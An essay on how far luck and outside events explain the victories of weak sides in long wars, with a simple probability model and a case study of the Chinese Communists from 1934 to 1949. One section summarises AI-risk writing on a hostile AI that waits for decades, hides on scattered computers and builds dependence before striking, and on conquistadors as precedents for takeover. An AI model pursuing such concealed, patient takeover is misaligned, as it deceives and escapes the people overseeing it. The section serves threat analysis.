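# Luck and outside events in the victories of weak sides in protracted wars

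## What counts as luck in a long war

In 1936 the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a poor corner of north-west China and could barely feed its army. Japan then invaded China, and by 1949 the CCP ruled the country.

The CCP is one of several weak sides that avoided decisive battle for years and eventually won. The American colonies did the same against Britain, with a French army and fleet beside them at the end, and other rebels have outlasted an opponent that collapsed or lost its patron. Each of these winners got help from something it did not control. People have long disputed how much of such a victory is due to skill and how much to luck, partly because "luck" can mean several things.

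A protracted war is a war that the weaker side deliberately prolongs, avoiding decisive battle until the balance changes. The best-known statement of the idea is *On Protracted War* (Mao 1938), a series of lectures that Mao Zedong, the CCP's leader, gave ten months after the Japanese invasion. He argued that China would win, but slowly, rejecting the opinions then current in China that Japan was bound to subjugate the country or that China would win quickly. He said China should refuse major decisive battles early on, wear the Japanese down with mobile columns and peasant guerrillas, and attack fortified positions only late in the war, once it had armed itself with captured and foreign weapons.

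"Fabian strategy" is a narrower term for fighting by delaying, harassing the enemy and refusing major battle. It is named after the Roman commander Quintus Fabius Maximus, whose war is a good place to begin because his delay owed so little to luck.

### Fabius against Hannibal

By 217 BC Hannibal, the general of Rome's rival Carthage, had crossed the Alps and badly beaten two Roman armies. The Romans made Fabius dictator, an emergency office with supreme command. Fabius marched four legions to within about six miles of Hannibal's camp but refused to fight. Hannibal drew up his army in front of the Roman camp, waited, and left. From then on Fabius moved parallel to the Carthaginians, took the best ground before they could reach it, and killed or captured men who strayed too far in search of food. His own soldiers had full stores and never had to forage. Many Romans called him a coward, and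 his deputy, Marcus Minucius, pressed for battle while Hannibal laid waste to the rich plain around Capua.

Fabius had reason to refuse battle. Hannibal's soldiers had fought since their youth, and his cavalry was much stronger than Rome's. Rome's advantage was that it could replace its losses. The Greek biographer Plutarch, in *Fabius Maximus* (1914 translation), writes that Fabius had "plenty of time, money, and men" with which to wear out a small army with few resources. A few years before the war, the Romans and their allies had listed more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry able to bear arms. Hannibal had entered Italy with fewer than 20,000 men, though many Gauls soon joined him.

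A year later the Romans lost patience. They sent eight legions and an equal number of allied infantry to crush Hannibal at Cannae, where he surrounded them and, by one ancient count, killed about 70,000. Rome had deep reserves and raised more men, but this caused hardship at home. The historian Theodor Mommsen, whose account Ellopos reproduces, assumed that every man fit for service between his seventeenth and forty-sixth year was under arms, while slaves, old men, women and children worked the fields that were still usable. The land tax came in irregularly. The Romans went back to avoiding Hannibal in the open field, and they finally beat him in Africa fifteen years after Fabius took command.

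Delay was risky because Rome's allies might have deserted while Hannibal burned their land, and after Cannae some did. But Fabius was giving Rome time to turn men and money it already had into armies, not waiting for a rescue. Plutarch says Fabius encouraged the people with religious observances and put his own hopes of victory in himself. Plutarch admired him and wrote about three centuries later, so the remark is better evidence of Fabius's reputation than of his thoughts, but the argument from Rome's manpower doesn't depend on it.

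When a side plays for time, it helps to ask what it is waiting for and who controls that thing. China, as Mao described it, was in something like Rome's position, a vast country facing a smaller one that lacked the men, money and raw materials for a long war. But the CCP could expect very little from time alone in its other war, against the Nationalists (the ruling party, or Kuomintang, under Chiang Kai-shek), who had the larger army and the larger population to draw on. In December 1936 Chiang flew to the north-west to oversee the destruction of the last Communist stronghold.

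### Three grades of outside event

An outside event, or exogenous shock, is a sudden change that alters the balance of a war and arises largely outside the weak side's control. Control comes in degrees, and it is useful to distinguish three.

An *independent event* would have happened whatever the weak side did. Japan's invasion of China in 1937 is the usual example. An *invited event* is one that the weak side sought but another power decided, such as France's entry into the American Revolution. An *induced event* is a change on the strong side that the war itself helped cause. In 1974, for example, Portuguese officers weary of fighting guerrillas in Africa overthrew their own government, and the colonies soon became independent.

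Whether an event is "outside" also depends on the war being considered. Japan's invasion of China was an outside event only in the contest between the two Chinese parties, since in China's struggle with Japan it was the war itself. Even in the contest between the parties, it may not have been entirely independent, because the CCP had been urging resistance to Japan for some time. But Mao said in July 1936 that Japan's policy on the continent was already fixed and that its programme included the lower Yangtze valley and the southern seaports, which supports calling the invasion an outside event. His statement should be treated with some caution because he was arguing against compromise with Japan.

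The grade of an event determines how much credit the winner deserves. A weak side deserves no credit for an independent event, only for surviving until it happened and for what it did afterwards. It shares the credit for an invited event. American envoys had to make their case in Paris and American soldiers had to look worth backing, but the French government had its own quarrel with Britain and could have refused. The weak side deserves most of the credit for an induced event, since the purpose of a long war of attrition is to break the enemy's will or government. Luck still plays a part, because a different government might have borne the same losses for another ten years.

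Events do not always fit neatly into one grade of luck. During the war with Hannibal, the Romans in Spain benefited from a defection that they had not planned but had done much to bring about. Hannibal had left the sons of leading Iberian families as hostages at Saguntum. Abilyx, an Iberian noble known for his loyalty to Carthage, persuaded the Carthaginian commander to let him take them home, then delivered them to the Romans, who won the families' goodwill by returning them. Abilyx changed sides because Rome had just won a battle at sea and pushed its army across the Ebro, and he had concluded that Rome now had the better prospects.

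Scholars explaining why weak sides win tend to favour one part of this picture. A review in Small Wars Journal of Jeffrey Record's book *Beating Goliath*, which examines eleven wars from the American Revolution to Iraq, sets out the main positions. Andrew Mack argued that the strong side loses the political will to fight sooner because, unlike the weak side, it is not fighting for survival. Gil Merom argued that democracies in particular lose because they find it hard to escalate to the brutality that would win. In both accounts the decisive change is an induced one. Ivan Arreguín-Toft emphasised strategy, especially strong powers' use of a direct approach against opponents who avoid open battle. His account gives the weak side's skill a larger role. Record objected that all three neglected foreign help, which he found consistently accompanied insurgent victory. Foreign help is usually an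 invited event. Record also concluded that the stronger side usually wins and that outside aid does not guarantee victory for the weak. Eleven wars are too few to settle which factor matters most, and several of them had all of these factors at once.

### Necessity, foresight and use

Two people can agree on the grade of an event and still mean different things by "luck". "The Communists were lucky" may mean that they would have lost without the invasion, that they could not have foreseen it, or that they did nothing special to profit from it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

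Whether an event was necessary for a weak side's victory depends on what would have happened without it, which can rarely be answered with a yes or no. It is more sensible to ask how far the event raised the weak side's chances. The historian Iwatani, in *How the War with Japan Saved the Chinese Communist Party*, treats the outbreak of full-scale war as the turning point and holds that the party's future was in serious doubt until then. Even so, the party might have survived without the war. Six months before the invasion, one of Chiang's own generals had taken him captive, and Chiang had verbally agreed to halt his campaign against the Communists, though that truce might not have held if Japan had not invaded.

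The CCP has a fair claim to foresight. In July 1936, a year before the invasion, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that China could defeat Japan on three conditions: a united front within China, an international front against Japan, and a revolutionary movement in Japan and its colonies. Two of the three lay outside China. He also said that Japan wanted the Philippines, Siam, Indochina, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and within six years Japanese troops were in all of them. The revolution in Japan never came. Mao chose these excerpts from the interview for his 1938 lectures to show that events had proved him right, so they present his judgment at its best. Japan had also seized Manchuria five years before the interview, so expecting more war from it did not take unusual foresight.

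Foreseeing an event gives a weak side no more control over it, but it does change the gamble, because a movement that expects a war between its enemies can prepare for one. Mao seems to have seen the danger of relying on such hopes too. He criticised people who had said during the battle for Shanghai that three months of fighting would be enough to bring in Soviet troops, and he called China's own strength "the main thing".

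A weak side's victory can also depend on how well it uses its luck. Iwatani credits the CCP's revival to "strokes of luck and accidents of history" and also to leaders who knew how to seize them. The party used the Japanese invasion to win legal status from Chiang, then kept much of its strength in the mountains and recruited on a huge scale. The Nationalists faced the same invasion and lost the country, so the invasion alone cannot explain the outcome. But the CCP may still have needed it. How well a party exploited an event doesn't show whether it would have won without that event, though admirers of guerrilla leaders often assume it does.

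### Patience as a strategy for AI

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have made an argument that resembles the case for protracted war. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, suggests that an advanced AI with hostile aims could spend years or decades gathering resources and trust, until people depended on it too heavily to resist. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* is a player's account of an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The players shut down a rogue AI across the world, but only after it had hidden itself on a few scattered computers, and most of them judged that it would probably rebuild its power from there. The players were informed, but this was only their opinion during a game. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, explicitly makes the comparison with insurgents, describing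 small groups of strategic actors whose effectiveness depends partly on staying hidden in a much larger population, and studies how that population might expose them.

Guerrillas who started very weak often seem to have needed luck as well as patience. There is a similar dispute over quicker conquests. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that small European forces overran great empires with only modest advantages in technology and cunning, and that three such conquerors were unlikely to have come from one small region in one short period by coincidence. Readers objected that disease explained much of their success. Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* also uses Pizarro as a precedent for AI, but notes that he exploited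 an existing civil war and a population weakened by disease. Kokotajlo's best counterexample is Afonso, who took ports around the Indian Ocean without help from plague or civil war. But none of these men had to survive for decades in hiding, so their campaigns are a poor guide to what waiting can achieve.

### What the evidence can settle

A formal model of waiting can show how often outside events would have to occur for patience to be a sound plan, but historical evidence is needed to establish how often they do occur. Historians who study a single war closely can find out who decided what, and so whether an event was independent, invited or induced. But they cannot observe how the war would have gone without that event. The closest substitute is to compare places within one war. Japanese troops occupied some Chinese counties and not others, so a researcher can check whether the Communists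 gained more in the occupied counties. An effect on recruitment in one county, however, does not by itself show an effect on who ruled China.

Famous victories are a biased sample because there are fewer books about the movements that waited and were destroyed. Researchers therefore need to study the failures too, including movements that held out for an ally that never arrived. The best evidence on skill comes from cases where two rebel movements met the same event and only one benefited, since the event cannot explain the difference between them. Statistics on many insurgencies can show how often weak sides win and how often the winners had foreign backing, but they reduce each war to a few coded facts. A foreign sponsor may also have picked rebels who were going to win anyway.

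## Theory: waiting as a bet on an outside event

A weak side that refuses battle is betting that something useful will happen before its enemy destroys it. In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz argued that armed opponents stop fighting only because one of them expects a better moment later. The other side should then strike at once, but he thought it often doesn't, because defence is stronger than attack and because commanders know little about their opponents and tend to overestimate them. So a weak side may well get some time, though it can't know how much.

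### A race between two events

A simple model of the bet uses three numbers. The arrival rate, *a*, is the chance per year that a favourable outside event occurs. The defeat rate, *d*, is the chance per year that the enemy destroys the weak side while it waits. The capacity to exploit, *q*, is the chance that the weak side turns a favourable event into victory. The model assumes for now that *a* and *d* are constant and don't affect each other, and that the weak side cannot win without an event. The last assumption usually holds for a small band of rebels in the hills, but not for Rome under Fabius, which had the men to win unaided.

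To find the chance that the event comes before defeat, take a single day. The chance that the event comes that day is about *a*/365 and the chance of defeat is about *d*/365. On most days neither happens, and the next day starts from the same position. Sooner or later one of them does happen, and the chance that it is the favourable event is that event's share of the total:

*a* / (*a* + *d*)

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* (2013) treats the problem as a race in which each runner's chance of finishing first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The weak side still has to make use of the event, so its chance of victory is

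*q* × *a* / (*a* + *d*)

If *a* = 0.05 (one useful event every twenty years on average), *d* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.5, the weak side has a one in three chance of seeing the event before defeat and a one in six chance of winning. The wait ends, with either the event or defeat, after an average of six years and eight months.

If the leaders halve the defeat rate to 0.05, perhaps by hiding better, the chance of seeing the event rises to one in two and the chance of victory to one in four. Doubling the arrival rate would have the same effect, because only the ratio of *a* to *d* matters. A movement in a region where outside events are rare can therefore compensate by being harder to destroy.

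That holds only if the movement can wait for as long as it takes. Leaders grow old and money runs out. With a limit of *T* years, the chance of seeing the event in time becomes

*a* / (*a* + *d*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *d*)*T*))

The part in the outer brackets is the chance that either the event or defeat has come by year *T*. It follows from a formula for random waits in Sheffield's *Exponential random variables*. With the same rates as before and a limit of ten years, the movement has about a 26% chance of seeing the event, a 52% chance of being defeated first, and a 22% chance of still waiting.

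A ten-year deadline makes doubling the event's arrival rate more valuable than halving the movement's defeat rate. Doubling the arrival rate raises the chance of seeing the event from 26% to 43%, while halving the defeat rate raises it only to 32%. Even a movement that nobody could destroy would have only a 39% chance of seeing the event before the deadline.

### Why luck has no fixed share

Skill works mainly through the defeat rate, *d*, and the capacity to exploit an outside event, *q*. Good leaders lower *d* by retreating in time, keeping secrets and staying on good terms with the villagers who feed them. They raise *q* by keeping an organisation that can grow quickly when the enemy is busy elsewhere. Luck works mainly through *a*, since leaders do not control whether an independent event occurs. The division is rough, because mountains also lower the defeat rate and a movement may have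 started near them by chance.

One way to describe the role of luck in a victory is to give it a share, as Niccolò Machiavelli did in *The Prince*. He judged that fortune decides half of what people do and leaves them "the other half, or perhaps a little less". He also compared fortune to a river in flood. A town can't stop a flood, but it can build banks before one comes, which in the model corresponds to working on *d* and *q*. The comparison is a good one, but his figure of one half is harder to defend.

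Because the terms multiply, there is no single way to divide a difference in the chance of victory between luck and skill. The movement above has one chance in six. Another movement with the same defeat rate, but in a more turbulent region (*a* = 0.10) and with no wasted opportunities (*q* = 1), wins half the time, a lead of 33 percentage points. If the first movement gets the second's luck, its chance rises by 8 points, and getting the second's skill then adds 25. If it gets the skill first, skill and luck add about 17 points each. Luck therefore explains a quarter or half of the lead, depending on the order, and both orders are valid. The order matters because extra luck raises the chance of victory more for a movement that is better at using it.

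Clausewitz similarly described an enemy's power of resistance as the product of two inseparable factors, its means and the strength of its will. We can still calculate how the stronger movement would have done without one of its advantages. Its chance would have fallen from one half to one third without its turbulent region, and to one quarter without its unusual skill. Those two losses don't add up to the 33-point lead, nor should we expect them to.

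Clausewitz went further than Machiavelli on the role of chance in general. He thought that no other human activity was so constantly in touch with chance, and that war was the one most like "a gambling game". But he argued that the more room there is for accident, the more room there is for courage and self-reliance, and that a theory of war has to allow for both. In the model, a bold commander can accept a higher defeat rate in return for something else. Whether that was wise depends on the numbers at the time, and the result of one war is little evidence of what they were.

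### 120 movements

Of 120 movements with the original numbers, the enemy destroys 80 on average before any useful event comes. The other 40 see the event, and 20 of those win. So only one movement in three gets its chance, and only one in six wins. A historian who reads only about the 20 victories will find a favourable event in every one and may wrongly conclude that patient rebels get their chance in the end.

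Looking only at winners creates a selection effect. In the model, a weak side cannot win without an outside event, so every winner must have had one. If nearly all real winners had outside help, that would suggest that weak sides need help to win, but it would not show how often they get it.

Looking only at winners also makes the wait seem shorter than it is. The 20 winners would have waited an average of six years and eight months for their event, although such events come only once in twenty years. Most of the movements that needed to wait longer were destroyed before their event came. An estimate of the arrival rate based on the winners alone would be three times the true value.

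The 20 winners teach us nothing about leadership, because all 120 movements were equally able, though biographers could still praise the leaders of each winning movement. If half of the movements are instead more careful, with a defeat rate of 0.05, 15 of the 60 careful movements win and 45 still lose, while 10 of the 60 ordinary ones win. Careful movements are then half of those that started and 60% of those that won, but a researcher can detect this effect of skill only by also counting the losers.

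### More realistic versions

Outside events can also help the enemy, which may find a new ally or benefit when a neighbour that sheltered the rebels closes its border. If harmful events come as often as helpful ones and half of them are fatal, they add 0.025 to the defeat rate, and the chance of victory falls from one in six to one in seven. The loss is small because the movement was already in great danger. For a well-hidden movement with a defeat rate of 0.02, the same harmful events would cut the chance of victory from 36% to 26%, so turbulent times help a fairly safe movement less.

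The defeat rate is also unlikely to stay constant. A new movement has few recruits and little experience, so suppose that its defeat rate is 0.30 for three years and 0.05 after that. At the start it has about a 13% chance of victory. If it is still waiting after three years, it has a 25% chance, even if its leaders have learned nothing. The defeat rate can also rise, for example when the enemy builds roads and recruits informers, and then each further year of waiting is a worse bet than the last.

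Some research on the length of wars appears to support a constant rate. *Predictions of War Duration* (2025) compares the ending of wars between 1480 and 1941 to radioactive decay, in which the time remaining doesn't depend on the time already passed. The paper also cites Bennett and Stam, who analyzed 78 wars and concluded that how long a war will last doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. But the curve that the paper fits to its data rises to a peak at 1.8 years before it falls, whereas a constant rate would make the shortest wars the most common. The data also mix many kinds of war and every kind of ending, so they are weak evidence about the rate at which rebels are destroyed, and a constant defeat rate is best treated as a simplifying assumption.

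Invited and induced events raise *a*, so the arrival rate isn't pure luck either. When several kinds of event arrive independently of one another, their rates add. A movement might have a rate of 0.05 for independent events, 0.03 for an alliance that its envoys are seeking and 0.02 for a collapse of the enemy's government under the strain of the war. The total is 0.10, which brings the chance of victory back to one in four, and half of the events that reach this movement would have come anyway.

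Clausewitz wrote that breaking up the enemy's alliances or gaining new allies could be a quicker way to reach the goal than defeating its army. He added that allies act of their own will and often join only after a war has begun, to restore the balance of power. A losing side therefore has some reason to hope for help if its defeat would worry others.

An army may need to attack to impress a possible ally, but attacking is dangerous. With no time limit, a campaign that raises *a* and *d* by the same proportion does not change the chance of victory, so attacking helps only if it raises the arrival rate *a* by a larger proportion than *d*. A deadline makes attacking more attractive. Raising both rates by 60%, for example, would lift the chance of seeing the event within ten years from 26% to about 30%, because fewer movements would run out of time.

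For induced events, Clausewitz advised the weak side to wear the enemy out by limiting its own aims and resisting until the enemy's losses and effort outweigh what it hopes to gain. He warned that endurance alone would not be fighting, since the defender still has to destroy enough of the enemy's strength to make it give up. In the model, this corresponds to an arrival rate that rises as the war goes on. Clausewitz's example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, who saved his strength through the Seven Years' War until the powers allied against him found the war much more draining than they had expected and made peace. Clausewitz didn't mention there that the Russian empress Elizabeth had died in 1762 and that her successor took Russia out of the war. Frederick's patience and her death both helped him, but his patience did not cause her death.

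Help may also come as a series of smaller events. Suppose a movement needs three, one after another, and each arrives at a rate of 0.15 a year, three times the rate of the single large event. The average wait for all three is still twenty years. But the movement must avoid defeat during each of the three waits, with a 0.6 chance each time, so its chance of getting all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, compared with 33% for the single large event. The single event is more likely to come early than the full series, so a movement in great danger is better off hoping for one large event than for gradual improvement with the same average wait.

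If each small gain also makes the movement safer by halving the defeat rate, the chance of reaching the third gain rises to 39%. A captured arsenal or a newly friendly district can help the movement more by protecting it than by bringing it closer to victory.

### How often outside events come

Nobody has measured the arrival rate for weak sides in general, but there are good counts of how often wars begin. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, Lewis Fry Richardson (1944) used Quincy Wright's list of wars, which contained 299 outbreaks in the 432 years from 1500 to 1931, or about 0.69 a year. He counted the years with no outbreak, one outbreak and so on, and compared the totals with a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when events occur independently at a constant average rate.

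| Wars beginning in the year | Actual number of years | Poisson expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 216.2 |
| 1 | 142 | 149.7 |
| 2 | 48 | 51.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| More than 4 | 0 | 0.3 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Richardson found the same pattern in his own list of 63 smaller conflicts that began between 1820 and 1929. He suggested that every year contains many occasions when a war might break out, each with a small probability of leading to one. He noted that marriages also follow statistical patterns, though each couple has its own story, so the pattern doesn't make wars accidents in the ordinary sense. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, quoted in University of Colorado Boulder (2018), similarly says that human decisions play a critical part in particular wars but have much less influence on the long-run pattern.

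The steady rate held only over short periods. Richardson's figures fitted the Poisson pattern when he counted outbreaks by single years or three-year periods, but not by periods of 9, 27 or 54 years. The 54 years from 1716 to 1769 had 16 outbreaks, while the 54 years from 1824 to 1877 had 54. There was no lasting trend, since the first half of the whole period had 143 outbreaks and the second half 156. A constant arrival rate is therefore a fair assumption for a few years of waiting but a poor one for a generation. Rebels who took up arms in 1716 could not have known that they were entering an unusually quiet half-century.

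Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, repeated the test with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps were again consistent with a Poisson process. Large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, came once every 6.2 years up to 1939 and once every 12.8 years afterwards. Clauset calculated that a constant process would often produce such a lull, which would have to last about another century to be firm evidence of a change. With so few large wars, the test could easily miss a real shift, so the result is consistent with a constant rate but does not prove one. Coulson, in *Likelihood of Major War*, also found no evidence that the world is becoming more peaceful, and expected at least one smaller conflict to break out every year.

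Very large upheavals are rare. Clauset estimated that a war as deadly as the Second World War occurs about once every 161 years. If a movement needed an upheaval of that size, the arrival rate would be about 0.006 per year. With the original defeat rate and capacity to exploit the upheaval, the movement's chance of victory would be 3%.

Smaller wars are common, but most are of no use to any given movement. A war between two South American republics did not help rebels in Burma. *Exponential Distribution and Poisson Processes* states that if each event in a Poisson process counts with probability *p*, the events that count arrive at *p* times the original rate. Clauset's figure amounts to 0.52 interstate wars a year. Suppose one in ten involves the state the rebels are fighting, which is a high estimate for most states, and one in four of those wars damages it badly enough to matter. The arrival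 rate is then 0.013, or one useful war in 76 years, and the chance of victory is about 6%. The two fractions are invented, but any plausible ones would greatly reduce the rate.

Other kinds of event raise the estimate of *a* again. Clauset notes that civil wars were about three times as numerous as wars between states, and a civil war, coup or bankruptcy in the country that finances the enemy could help the rebels as much as an invasion. Adding these together would give a better estimate, though each needs the same filtering, and some of them will hurt the rebels' own sponsor.

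The arrival rate also differs greatly between movements. Wars worldwide begin at a roughly steady rate, but *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that the gaps between conflicts involving the same two states follow a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. Two states that have fought recently are therefore much more likely to fight again soon than two that have long been at peace. Japan had recently seized Manchuria, so the CCP in 1936 probably had a far higher arrival rate than most equally weak movements.

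## How the Chinese Communists survived and won, 1934 to 1949

Late in 1933 the CCP ruled a small state in the hills of south-east China, the Chinese Soviet Republic. It covered about 70,000 square kilometres and had more than 3.4 million people, with courts, schools, police and a currency (Opper 2020, *People's Wars in China, Malaya, and Vietnam*). Chiang had already sent four large campaigns against it, and his next one destroyed it in about a year. From then on, the party's fate repeatedly depended on other people's decisions.

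### The Long March

On the advice of German officers, Chiang surrounded and divided the republic with blockhouses, ditches and barriers. The republic was also failing from within. The historian Frank Dikötter told The Wire China that the party had taken so much grain and so many men that villagers left their fields fallow, and that people began leaving, first in small numbers and then in large ones.

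In October 1934 about 80,000 people broke out. They had no settled destination, and some carried office furniture and a printing press. *How Communism Won China* (Chatwin, 2026) recounts that the Nationalists ambushed them at the Xiang River, where an estimated 10,000 died, and that thousands more deserted. Iwatani estimates that the army fell from a peak of some 300,000 to about 10,000 by January 1935. Dikötter thinks that only 6,000 to 8,000 people completed the march. These figures overstate the movement's total losses, because other Communist columns reached the north-west later. Even so, at the end of 1936 the party had only about 40,000 members in a country of half a billion.

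Chiang caused this disaster, which nearly defeated the CCP, so it does not count as a favourable event of any grade. The imaginary movement in the model has a one-in-ten chance of defeat each year, which would be much too low for the CCP in 1934.

The marchers survived partly through judgment and partly through luck. Mao and his colleague Zhou Enlai took most of the troops north, although Zhang Guotao, who commanded another Communist army, wanted to go south. Local guerrillas had secured a base in northern Shaanxi just in time to receive the marchers. In *Accidental Holy Land*, a history of the revolution in that region, Joseph Esherick rejects the idea that the revolution was an inevitable peasant response to poverty. According to Chatwin's summary of Dikötter's argument, Chiang also used the pursuit as an excuse to crush provincial resistance to his rule.

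### Moscow's money and Chiang's kidnapping

The marchers had reached a region that could hardly feed an army. They had also lost radio contact with the Communist International, or Comintern, the Moscow-run organisation that had funded most of the party's spending in its first decade. They restored contact in June 1936, and the Comintern then sent about $2 million, which Iwatani credits with averting disaster. This was an invited event, since Moscow could have refused. But the CCP had begun as the Comintern's Chinese branch, so getting this money took less skill than winning over a backer with no ties to the party.

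In return, Moscow pressed the CCP through the Comintern to form a united front with Chiang, even though he was trying to destroy the party. Stalin feared a joint attack by Germany and Japan, and he thought Chiang, with about two million troops, was a far more useful partner against Japan than the Communists.

Chiang refused to stop fighting the Communists until two of his own generals kidnapped him. One of them, Zhang Xueliang, was the son of a Manchurian warlord and had taken the blame when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. Chiang's policy was to pacify China before resisting Japan, and he sent Zhang to fight the Communists. Zhang lost three divisions and began looking for a way to end the fighting. In April 1936 he met the Communist leader Zhou Enlai, and they agreed not to attack each other. The Communists reached a similar understanding with Yang Hucheng, the other main commander in the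 area. When Chiang flew to Xi'an in December to press the campaign, the two generals' bodyguards stormed his quarters and seized him.

The Comintern told the CCP to settle the matter peacefully. Chiang agreed to stop his campaign if the Communists put their army under his command, which they never intended to do. He went free after thirteen days.

Zhang's kidnapping of Chiang was only partly luck, although Dikötter treats it as a remarkable stroke of luck. The Communists helped change Zhang's mind, both by courting him for about a year and because fighting them had done him so much harm. Japan was also a factor, since Zhang wanted to fight the Japanese and hoped that the Communists could bring him Soviet help. The luckiest part may have been Chiang's willingness to bargain. Iwatani thinks that if Chiang had refused, the Nationalist army would quickly have encircled both the Communists and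 Zhang's men.

### Eight years of war with Japan

Fighting with Japan broke out near Beijing on 7 July 1937. Chiang at first thought the clash unimportant and would not let Communist troops serve under their own commanders. By the end of the month he needed them in the north badly enough to agree, and in September he in effect recognised the party as legal and accepted its control of certain regions. The invasion was Japan's decision and largely independent of the CCP, but the party quickly used it, drafting a manifesto for a united front within eight days of the first shots.

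For several years Chiang helped fund the Communists. According to Dikötter, the central government supplied 75 to 90 per cent of the finances of Yan'an, the Communist capital. Iwatani says that the Nationalists never gave as much as they had promised. Both may be right, because Yan'an was so poor that even a modest subsidy could make up most of its budget. In 1941 the government's payments and Soviet support both ended. Famine followed, and the region survived by growing opium.

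The Nationalists did most of the fighting against Japan. They held out at Shanghai for almost three months, and in 1938 they inflicted 30,000 casualties at Tai'erzhuang. *Mao's Protracted War*, by the American officer Woodmansee, compares Mao's theory with the course of the war. It finds that the CCP committed a full division to a formal battle only once, in an ambush at Pingxing Pass in September 1937. It also attributes to Mao a remark that 70 per cent of the party's effort went to its own growth, 20 per cent to compromise and 10 per cent to fighting Japan.

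When the party did attack on a large scale, it suffered heavy losses, and by 1941 the war that had saved it in 1937 was threatening to destroy it. In August 1940 it launched the Hundred Regiments campaign against railways, mines and isolated forts across north China. The Japanese responded with what became known as the "Three All" policy of killing, burning and destroying everything in areas that supported the guerrillas. During 1941 the Eighth Route Army, the party's main force, shrank from 400,000 to 350,000, and the population under its control fell from 80 million to 50 million. In January of that year Nationalist troops also attacked the New Fourth Army, the other main Communist force, and inflicted 9,000 casualties.

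The party recovered partly through its own efforts. It cut its administration, relied more on village militias and imposed discipline through the Rectification Campaign, in which interrogators tortured thousands of members into false confessions. It also benefited from Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941. Japan began moving its best units from China to the Pacific and replacing them with older men who were less willing to fight. General Okamura Yasuji, who had commanded in north China, told an American officer that there would have been no Communists in Beijing if the Americans had not entered the Pacific war when they did. Okamura had reason to blame his failure on events elsewhere, though the troop transfers were real. Chinese resistance may have helped push Japan into the wider war, but most of that resistance was Nationalist, so the CCP deserves little credit for it.

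The Communists benefited again in the spring of 1944, when Japan sent 620,000 front-line troops through Nationalist territory in Operation Ichi-Go. Japan wanted to break Chiang's army and take the airfields from which American B-29 bombers might reach Japan. At Hengyang 16,000 Chinese soldiers held off six Japanese divisions for 47 days, but the Japanese took the airfields and badly damaged Chiang's forces. As the Nationalists fell back, the Communists spread along the railways and into the smaller cities.

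Ichi-Go was independent of the CCP's actions, because Japan was reacting to American air power. But the Nationalists were partly to blame for the damage it did. In Henan province, the Japanese overran 30 Nationalist divisions, and peasants worn down by famine and taxes refused to help the government's soldiers. Some rose up to help the Japanese instead.

Sources differ a good deal on how fast the Communists grew.

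| | Iwatani | Dikötter in The Wire China | Woodmansee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party members, 1936–37 | 30,000 | 40,000 | – |
| Party members, 1940 | 800,000 | about 290,000 | – |
| Troops, 1936–37 | – | 40,000 | 45,000 to 90,000 |
| Troops, 1940 | 500,000 | – | 400,000 |
| Troops, 1945 | 1,270,000 | – | 1,029,000 |

Dikötter's 1940 figure follows from his statement that China then had one party member for every 1,700 people, a ratio he thinks even then came from inflated Comintern numbers. Woodmansee's figure for the same year covers only the Eighth Route Army, which may explain why it is lower than Iwatani's. Mitter (2026), in *The violence at the heart of the CCP*, writes that the party had more than a million members by the end of the war.

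The army of 1945 was weaker than its size suggests. By Woodmansee's count, it doubled from 507,000 after Mao ordered militia units into the regular army that April, so about half of its soldiers had recently been part-time village fighters. Even so, the lowest estimate of the army's size in 1945 is more than ten times the highest for 1937. Historians still argue over whether patriotism led peasants to join, and comparisons between counties can help answer that question.

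### What Mao expected

Mao's 1938 lectures were about China's war with Japan, not the CCP's war with the Nationalists. He expected the war with Japan to have three stages. Japan would advance until it ran short of troops. A long stalemate would follow, with guerrillas fighting behind Japanese lines. Finally, the Chinese would counter-attack and drive the invaders out.

Two of Mao's three conditions for victory depended on events abroad. He wrote that in the last stage "China's strength alone will not be sufficient", and that China would also need international support and changes inside Japan. He criticized those who hoped for a Soviet rescue for counting on help within months and neglecting to prepare for a long war. He thought China's size allowed it "to promote as well as await international help". In the model, this means raising the arrival rate while keeping the defeat rate low.

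Mao applied the same reasoning to Abyssinia (Ethiopia), which Italy had conquered in 1936. He mainly blamed bad leadership for the defeat, but added that the country was small and could not hold out until help came. He thought its remaining guerrillas could still win it back "when the world situation changes". British-led forces drove the Italians out in 1941.

Mao's forecast was wrong about the final stage, because the great Chinese counter-offensive never took place. Other powers, chiefly the United States, did most to defeat Japan. By the summer of 1945 Japanese troops were withdrawing from much of China, and Japan surrendered in August after the atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. China helped by tying down about a million Japanese soldiers, but peasant guerrillas did not wear down the Japanese army in the way Mao had described.

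Chiang also traded territory for time from the first months of the war, and Woodmansee thinks both leaders expected the Allies to beat Japan and leave the two of them to fight for China. Mao had already told party members in a confidential booklet that the compromise with Chiang was meant to weaken the Nationalists, and that the Red Army must remain independent under its new insignia. The CCP was therefore fighting two long wars at once. Its success against Chiang can't confirm a theory about the war against Japan, which outsiders largely won.

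In 1961 Mao told Japanese visitors that without Japan's invasion the Communists would still be in the mountains, unable to come to Beijing to watch the opera. He said that if he had to thank anyone, he would thank Japan's warlords. Wang (2012), in *Beijing's dangerous game (7)*, gives a fuller translation and warns that people often quote the remark out of context. Mao meant that the invasion had taught the Chinese people to unite and take up arms, and he likewise said that American imperialists had "educated" the Japanese. Mao (1964), in *Interview With The Japanese Socialists On The Theory Of The Intermediate Zone*, named Chiang, Japan and the United States as the three instructors who had taught him war.

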